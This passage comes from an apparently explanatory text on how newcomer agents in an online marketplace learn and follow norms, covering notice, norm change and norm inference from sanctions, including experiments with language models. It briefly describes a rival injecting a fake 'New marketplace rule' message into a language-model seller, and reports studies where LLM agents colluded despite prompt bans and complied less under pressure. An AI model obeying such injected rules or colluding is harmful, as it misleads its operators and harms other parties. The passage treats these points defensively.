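accept(seller, buyer, bid(€500, bicycle))
```

by which a seller accepts a bid of €500 for a bicycle. Here "accept" is a type of message, the content language defines how to write a bid, and the vocabulary defines the concepts of a bid, a bicycle and €500.

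Duplicate terms can cause trouble even within a single agent. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) assumes that basic facts are independent of one another, which rules out treating "not smoking" and "refraining from smoking" as separate facts. If a seller's software contains both "shipped" and "dispatched", and the marketplace's norm uses one term while the seller's plans use the other, the seller may fail to connect them.

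A common standard would help, but Kampik and colleagues observed in 2022 that FIPA, an earlier effort to standardise agent communication, had received little attention in recent years. The marketplace can publish its own definitions and test whether new sellers understand them. It could show a new seller the two runs of order 7 and ask on which day the seller in each run fulfilled or violated the norm. An agent that counts a printed label as shipping would answer "Wednesday" for both, and the marketplace could correct the error before the agent's first sale.

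### Proof that the agent was told

If seller 12 claims that it never received the three-day rule, the outcome depends on what evidence the marketplace kept.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What seller 12 could still argue |
|---|---|---|
| The marketplace's log of sent messages | The marketplace recorded a message as sent | The message never arrived |
| A receipt with seller 12's digital signature | Whoever holds the seller's key received the text | The agent could not interpret it |
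| A signed acceptance | The seller agreed to the text | A term was ambiguous |
| Correct answers to test cases | The agent could apply the rule at the time | Its owner has since replaced its model |

The receipt should contain a digital fingerprint of the text, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Otherwise the two sides could later disagree about which version the seller received. Both should keep a copy of the receipt.

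The marketplace can avoid collecting a receipt for every amendment if the original contract states that publication in the registry counts as notice after, for example, 14 days. Agents must then check the registry themselves, which is reasonable for those that can query it but harsh for those that can only react to specific instructions.

### Agents that cannot read the norm language

Some agents have no code for norms, and others can read a norm but not change their behaviour to fit it. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues distinguish three steps for an agent entering a new social setting: recognising the norms, deciding whether to follow them, and adapting its behaviour. The mechanism they design for the last step leaves the agent's original program in place.

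The mechanism turns norms written in temporal logic into simple rules about the current and next states. In their example, a rescue robot that enters a room must send its teammates a message before it leaves. The rules forbid leaving as long as the robot has not sent the message. The payment norm would become roughly

```
order_open ⇒ ○ ¬done(ask_for_transfer)
```

where ○ means "in the next state". At each step the agent may take any action that its own program would choose and that the rules allow. If there is none, the mechanism can pick another permitted action, even one that the program would not have chosen.

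The shipping norm fits less well, because van Riemsdijk and colleagues leave out rules that require something to happen at an unspecified later time. A designer could instead write that a seller with a paid, unshipped order must ship it next once the last hour before the deadline begins. The mechanism saves computation by checking only the current state, but this means the seller might reach that hour with an unpacked parcel and no way to comply.

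If an agent lacks such a mechanism, the marketplace can translate norms into instructions the agent already understands, such as an ordinary task with a due date. It can also restrict the roles it offers, since an agent that can't track deadlines may still be an acceptable buyer.

### Conflicts with norms the agent brings along

A newcomer already has instructions from its owner and may be subject to other organisations' rules. Suppose the company that runs seller 12 requires a four-day fraud check on every order above €500. The seller can comply with both this rule and the three-day limit until it receives an order above €500.

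Van Riemsdijk and colleagues distinguish two standards of compliance, which give different results in this case. Under weak compliance, an agent may stop running to avoid a violation, so seller 12 could comply by shutting down just before the deadline. Strong compliance requires the agent to keep running indefinitely without violating any norm. No agent can be strongly compliant with inconsistent norms. If the norms are consistent, some agent could in principle comply with all of them, but the agent that has applied may not be able to.

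Norms can conflict without plainly contradicting each other. Alechina and colleagues imagine two norms that forbid crossing a red light, one of which allows drivers to make amends by paying a fine. Whether these norms conflict depends on whether paying the fine fully makes up for the violation. The same question arises if seller 12's owner tells it to pay the late fee whenever the fraud check takes too long.

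Alechina and colleagues say that thorough conflict checks usually take too much computation to run while an agent is working, and they call for lighter methods. Joining is therefore a good time for a thorough check. Only the seller's side can run it, because the marketplace does not know the owner's rules. A seller that finds the conflict when it joins can ask for an exception or decline orders above €500, but if it finds the conflict on Thursday, with a €600 order due on Friday, it can only choose which norm to break.

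### Norms that change during a run

Norms may change often. In *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz propose a supervisor that uses a statistical model of the system to revise norms automatically when enforcing them appears not to work. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* lets agents request changes, which specialised agents turn into new or revised norms. Both approaches need a rule for what counts as a valid change, such as a majority vote or a notice signed by the operator. Without one, a rival could pass off an invented amendment to seller 12 as valid.

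Deciding what happens to existing norm instances is harder. Alechina and colleagues consider a norm that payments are due within a week of signing a contract. If the system extends the limit by another week, it also has to decide what happens to customers who have already signed. In *Towards runtime support for norm change from a monitoring perspective*, Gómez-Sebastià, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues name four operations a monitor should support. The table applies them to order 7, which the buyer paid for on Tuesday 3 March.

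| Operation | What the marketplace does on Wednesday 4 March | Effect on order 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Prospective promulgation | Introduces a one-day limit for payments from Wednesday on | Still due on Friday |
| Retroactive promulgation | Introduces a one-day limit for all payments since 1 March | Due on Wednesday |
| Abrogation | Cancels the three-day rule but keeps its earlier effects | Still due on Friday, if Tuesday's obligation counts as an earlier effect |
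| Annulment | Cancels the rule and all its earlier effects | No longer due under the rule |

The carrier scanned the parcel on Thursday, so the retroactive limit would turn the on-time run into a violation, even though the seller had kept the rule it accepted. Annulment is often difficult, if not impossible, to implement, according to Alechina and colleagues. For example, the marketplace could refund every late fee, but it could not restore the sales a seller lost while suspended.

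An obligation should normally stay under the version of the norm that was in force when it began. Singh and colleagues apply a similar principle to a network of ocean observatories, where scientists use instruments that belong to others. Once a user has begun a permitted interaction with an instrument, the owner cannot arbitrarily impose new terms. If two institutions end their partnership, existing norms can still require them to let running experiments finish. The marketplace should therefore store the norm's version number with each instance and keep each old version until the last order under it closes and the time for appeals has passed.

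Applying a more lenient version to existing orders can harm the other party. If the marketplace extended the limit from three days to five on Wednesday, seller 12 would benefit, but a buyer who had paid expecting a three-day limit would be worse off. Safety rules are the clearest case for immediate effect. A new ban on shipping a dangerous charger has to cover open orders. The monitor then has to cancel the obligations to ship it, because otherwise sellers will violate one norm by obeying the other.

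For prohibitions, it usually makes sense to judge an act by the version in force at the time. Suppose the marketplace extends the payment norm on Wednesday to forbid sending buyers a phone number. A seller that sent one on Tuesday complied, even if the order is still open. Agents also need time to learn of a change. If they query the registry once a day, some will act on the old version for up to 24 hours, so a change should take effect at least a day after publication.

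### Norms given to language models as text

An agent built on a language model can read norms in plain English, so the marketplace could deliver them without a formal language. The text can go into the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives with every request), a policy file it consults, or the description of a tool. The seller's owner controls the system prompt, and the marketplace cannot verify its contents. But the marketplace writes the descriptions of its own tools, so it could add the payment norm to the description of its messaging tool. A seller's model would normally receive that description along with the tool.

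Telling a model the norms is much easier than getting it to comply. In experiments by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, banning collusion in the prompt did not reliably reduce it among language-model agents. In MAC-Bench's simulated workplaces, GPT-5 agents complied far less under high pressure than without it. These experiments varied incentives and pressure but not how long the agents had been running, so they don't show whether a rule read on joining still affects an agent's behaviour weeks later.

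An agent may lose track of norms over time. When a run outgrows the text a model can process at once, the software around it often replaces older text with a summary, which may omit a norm. The smaller models that Alamdari and colleagues tested also had trouble with events far apart in a log, although they were judging records rather than following rules. The agent's software can reduce the risk by storing the norms outside the conversation and inserting the relevant one before each decision. A marketplace notice such as "ship order 7 by Friday" also reminds the agent of a norm, but only for a single case.

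Plain text also makes it easier to impersonate the marketplace. A rival could send seller 12 a message that begins "New marketplace rule", and a model may treat it as genuine. The seller's software should accept norms only from the registry or from messages the marketplace has signed.

Current protocols for connecting agents leave most of the work of communicating norms to their users. In its 2025 versions, the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, lets a provider supply general instructions, a description of each tool and hints such as whether the tool only reads data. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, which connects agents to one another, each agent publishes a card that lists its skills and explains how to log in. Either protocol can carry a norm as text, but in 2025 neither had standard fields for who must do what, by when and under what sanction. A marketplace that wanted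 other companies' agents to process these details reliably would have to define the fields itself and persuade those companies to support them.

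## Can a newcomer work out the norms by watching others?

A seller agent that has read every written norm may still not know all the norms that matter. Some exist only as shared expectations, such as sellers answering questions the same day. A registry may also be incomplete or list norms that nobody follows. In *A Bayesian approach to learning norms from observation in multi-agent systems*, Cranefield considers learning by observation useful when membership changes and nobody imposes norms centrally, or when the norms come from the participants.

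Watching others works best when violations draw visible sanctions. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines normative behaviour by conventional patterns of sanctioning, and conjectures that newcomers will adopt a group's existing norms because they observe its sanctions. An earlier version, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), states the important assumption that the newcomer already understands which actions are sanctions. A public reprimand is easy to recognise, but a buyer that stops replying may be punishing the seller or may have lost interest.

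### Looking for what precedes a sanction

Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, designed a method that starts from sanctions. In their example, agents in a park eat, move around and sometimes litter, and a few agents yell at those that litter. A newcomer recognises yelling as a sanction but doesn't know what caused it. It proceeds as follows:

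1. For each sanction, it records the last three actions of the punished agent.
2. It calculates the share of these records that contain each action, and keeps the actions that reach a threshold.
3. It combines the remaining actions into sequences of two and then three, and applies the threshold again. Repetitions count, because a group might tolerate littering once but not twice.
4. It asks a nearby agent whether each candidate is really forbidden.

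The paper's example has records of ten sanctions:

| Action or sequence | Share of records | Candidate at a 50% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | 100% | Yes |
| Litter | 100% | Yes |
| Move | 40% | No |
| Eat, then litter | 100% | Yes |
| Litter, then eat | 50% | Yes |
| Eat, litter, eat | 30% | No |

Eating looks as suspicious as littering because every punished agent had also eaten. The method doesn't check how often agents eat without being punished, so the newcomer can rule out eating only by asking a peer. Working out candidates first saves the newcomer from asking for a list of norms, which might be long and mostly irrelevant. It also makes it harder for a peer to invent a norm, although the peer can still lie about a candidate.

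The newcomer looks for obligations by checking which action is missing from the events before a sanction. Suppose the marketplace publishes a feed of order events and late fees. Orders that led to a fee contain a payment and a passed deadline. Orders with the same two events but no fee also contain a carrier scan, so the missing scan is the likely reason for the fee. Savarimuthu and colleagues suggest inferring obligations before prohibitions. Otherwise the newcomer might conclude that accepting payment is forbidden, because a payment precedes every late fee.

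One test of the method used 100 simulated agents, of which 46 littered and four punished littering. In a sample run, all the agents had identified the norm by step 91 if they could ask only punishers, and by step 7 if they could ask any agent that already knew it. The faster approach would spread a mistake just as quickly. In another test, agents moved between four parks. On average, 77 percent of agents knew the norm when they remembered the norms of parks they had visited, compared with 47 percent when they did not.

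### Comparing candidate norms by their odds

Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, published in 2016, use evidence from compliant behaviour as well as violations. For each candidate norm n, the newcomer calculates the odds that n is in force, compared with there being no norm at all. After each observation D, it updates them:

O(n | D) = O(n) × p(D | n) / p(D | no norm)

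Here O(n) is the odds before the observation, and p(D | n) is the probability of observing D if n is in force. This probability is the product of one part based on sanctions and another based on agents' plans. For sanctions, let u be the chance of a punishment unrelated to any norm, v the chance that somebody notices a violation, and s the chance that they then punish it. The probabilities are:

| | Sanction | No sanction |
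|---|---|---|
| Action breaks n | u + (1 − u)vs | (1 − u)(1 − vs) |
| Action does not break n | u | 1 − u |

For plans, the newcomer needs a list of the ways an agent could reach its goal. If a proportion c of agents choose only among compliant plans and the rest choose among all plans, the probability of the observed behaviour is

c × (share of compliant plans that match it) + (1 − c) × (share of all plans that match it)

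Suppose a new seller, seller 41, watches public listings. A listing can be plain, offer a discount, ask for a bank transfer, or do both. Seller 41 assumes that these four kinds are equally common when there is no norm. It considers two candidate norms, a ban on asking for transfers and a ban on discounts, and gives each starting odds of 0.5. It also assumes that u = 0.01, vs = 0.5 and c = 0.8.

A listing that complies with a candidate norm has a probability of 0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × ¼ = 0.45 if the norm is in force and 0.25 if there is no norm, so seeing one multiplies the odds that the norm is in force by 1.8. A listing that breaks the candidate norm has a probability of 0.05 if the norm is in force and 0.25 if there is no norm, so it multiplies the odds by 0.2. A reprimand for that listing multiplies the odds by a further 0.505 / 0.01 = 50.5, while the absence of a reprimand halves them. If the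 listing complies, whether it is reprimanded doesn't change the odds.

| Listing observed | Reprimand | Odds of a transfer ban | Odds of a discount ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer and discount | Yes | 0.5 × 10.1 = 5.05 | 0.5 × 10.1 = 5.05 |
| Discount only | No | × 1.8 = 9.09 | × 0.1 = 0.51 |
| Plain | No | × 1.8 = 16.4 | × 1.8 = 0.91 |
| Transfer only | Yes | × 10.1 = 165 | × 1.8 = 1.6 |

The first listing breaks both candidate norms, so it can't help tell them apart. The unpunished discount is then strong evidence against a discount ban. But the result is sensitive to missed sanctions. If the moderators had overlooked the last listing, the odds of a transfer ban would have fallen to 1.6, the same as for a discount ban.

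Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on agents moving through a random network of 35 points, with norms such as "never visit this point" or "after this point, go to that one next". They compared it with the sanction-mining method and with an earlier plan-recognition method, which assumes agents mostly comply. The table shows results after 20 observations. The first figure in each cell is precision, the share of the learner's own plans that complied with the real norms. The second is recall, the share of permitted plans that the learner recognised as permitted.

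| Chance that an agent ignores the norms | Bayesian odds | Sanction mining | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Cranefield and colleagues say the older methods failed because they inferred too many norms and ruled out permitted plans. This explanation fits plan recognition, which inferred about 27 norms, but not sanction mining, which inferred fewer than the Bayesian method's 18. The comparison also favours the Bayesian method because the test norms came from the language it uses. Even in the best case, about a third of its plans broke a norm. The method assumes that the newcomer knows other agents' goals and possible plans, and that sanctions follow violations immediately.

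### When a habit looks like a norm

Hollander and Wu say that normative agents must infer norms without confusing them with individual rules. This is difficult if nobody breaks the supposed norm. Suppose seller 41 sees ten listings, none of which asks for a transfer or draws a reprimand. Each listing multiplies the odds of a transfer ban by 1.8, so the odds rise from 0.5 to about 179. But sellers may avoid transfers because transfers are slow. If only 5 percent of listings would ask for one without a norm, each observation should multiply the odds by about 1.04, which gives 0.76 after ten listings. Cranefield and colleagues' formula can give popular plans more weight, but they treated all plans as equally likely in their experiments. A newcomer rarely knows how popular each option would be without the norm.

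Regimentation creates the same difficulty. If the gateway silently blocks every request for a transfer, seller 41 sees neither the attempts nor any sanctions. It cannot tell from the listings whether sellers are unable to ask for transfers or don't want to.

A lack of sanctions is also ambiguous. Savarimuthu and colleagues point out that it can mean either that nobody enforces a norm or that everybody follows it. Their agents periodically recheck what they have learned and drop norms they no longer see evidence for. In one simulated park, agents forgot two norms within about 100 steps of the last punisher leaving. Forgetting makes sense if the norm has lapsed, but an agent that forgets a norm everyone else still follows may be punished for breaking it.

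Some sanctions are also hard to connect with their causes. A newcomer that remembers only the last three events will miss the reason for a fine issued two days after the violation. If other agents sanction a seller by privately lowering their opinion of it, the newcomer may not detect the sanction at all.

A newcomer can also learn bad practice by watching others. If most sellers ship on the fourth day and the marketplace rarely charges the late fee, seller 41 may infer a four-day limit. The pattern is useful information about enforcement, but the three-day rule still binds the seller. Each newcomer that copies the delay makes it look more normal to the next one.

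### Language models in an unfamiliar group

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could learn norms they had not met in training. They placed a newcomer in simulated cafés, shops and other settings with five to nine scripted agents. Each group had one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as a forbidden exit or an unusual way of queuing. Any agent that broke the norm received a red cross that everyone could see. After 200 steps of practice, the newcomer had to complete new tasks using its final description of the norm. It succeeded at a task only if it finished without breaking the norm.

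| Newcomer | Successful tests in the familiar layout |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could usually follow a norm once told what it was, so its main difficulty was working the norm out. The human figure counts only the best performance on each of 25 norms, so a typical participant may have done worse. Li and colleagues also trained reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards and penalties, for a million steps on each norm. The better type succeeded in 12.7 percent of tests in the familiar layout and 2 percent in a new one, so it mostly failed to learn a rule it could apply elsewhere.

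The language models improved their descriptions of the norm most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol treated coming within six squares of an agent from another social group as forbidden. It saw other agents make 173 such moves without punishment, but dropped this rule only after receiving a penalty itself. Training a small model to choose permitted actions and judge other agents' moves raised its success rate from zero to 13.7 percent, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

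In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) used a less explicit sanction. A small language model joined two others that were discussing difficult exam questions. The group had a hidden writing norm, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the norm, the others withheld their reasoning and replied only "No response."

The newcomer could not learn the norms reliably by remembering the last ten discussions, even with a stronger model. Wynn and colleagues then added a component that compared the newcomer's messages with the group's and edited them to fit. This helped, but the results varied widely with the model and the norm. When individual members also had harmless writing habits, the newcomer copied these along with the norm. One component correctly identified a required symbol but wrongly classified another symbol and two odd words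 as required.

The problem remained when the habits left less room for an answer. Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave members habits such as writing a sonnet before answering. With the strongest model in the editing component, both accuracy and compliance fell by more than half. Young children, by contrast, copy unnecessary actions less when copying has a downside.

In NormGym, GPT-5.6 Sol handled irrelevant behaviour better. Li and colleagues took eight norms it had mastered and gave all the other agents a habit unrelated to the norm. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it kept a perfect score on six of the eight. The clearer sanctions may explain the difference, since a red cross marks a particular move, whereas "No response" could refer to anything in a message. But the experiments also used different models and tasks.

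### Breaking a rule to find out

Instead of trusting a peer, a newcomer can test a suspected norm by breaking it, as Savarimuthu and colleagues suggest. In the writing experiment, the newcomer could leave out one odd word at a time and see whether the others still replied.

Such tests give clear answers only if sanctions are reliable. Suppose seller 41 estimates the odds that a transfer ban exists at 5.05 and publishes a listing that asks for a transfer. Because the seller chose to break the suspected norm, only the sanction part of the calculation applies. A reprimand would raise the odds to about 255, but silence would only halve them because moderators miss half of violations. The odds would fall below one only after three unpunished violations.

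The harm from testing a norm by breaking it depends on the sanction and on who else could suffer. A warning about wording does a seller little harm, but a suspension could end its business. No seller should test a safety rule by shipping a dangerous charger. If there is an operator, asking it is better than breaking a norm to find out.

### Asking, looking up and watching

| | Asking a peer | Querying a registry | Observing |
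|---|---|---|---|
| What the newcomer learns | What the peer believes, or wants it to believe | The official norms | What agents do and what visibly draws sanctions |
| Can it reveal unwritten norms? | Yes, if the peer knows them | No | Yes, if behaviour or sanctions provide enough evidence |
| Main source of error | Lies and misunderstandings | Missing or outdated entries | Habits and missed sanctions |
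| Effort | A few questions | One query | Many observations and a list of candidates |

In the marketplace, seller 41 should start with the registry and watch other agents to find candidate norms that the registry leaves out. It can then ask several peers about specific ones. If the registry and observed practice disagree, following the stricter rule is usually safe, unless doing so would break another norm.

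A newcomer can reasonably follow an inferred norm that is still too uncertain to justify accusing another agent. If seller 41 wrongly infers a ban on discounts, it loses some sales by no longer offering them, but if it also reports another seller for offering one, that seller may lose its account. After 20 observations, the Bayesian learner wrongly treated 4 to 26 percent of permitted plans as forbidden, depending on how often other agents broke the norms. The accused seller may also have an exception that observers don't know about, like the longer deadline for custom furniture.

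False accusations can create evidence for a norm. If seller 41 publicly reprimands a seller for a discount, another newcomer that uses the same calculation will raise the odds of a discount ban from 0.5 to about 5, and may then reprimand someone else. Seller 41 can avoid this by checking the registry before it accuses anyone. If the registry doesn't settle the question, seller 41 can report the text of the listing and leave the verdict to the operator.
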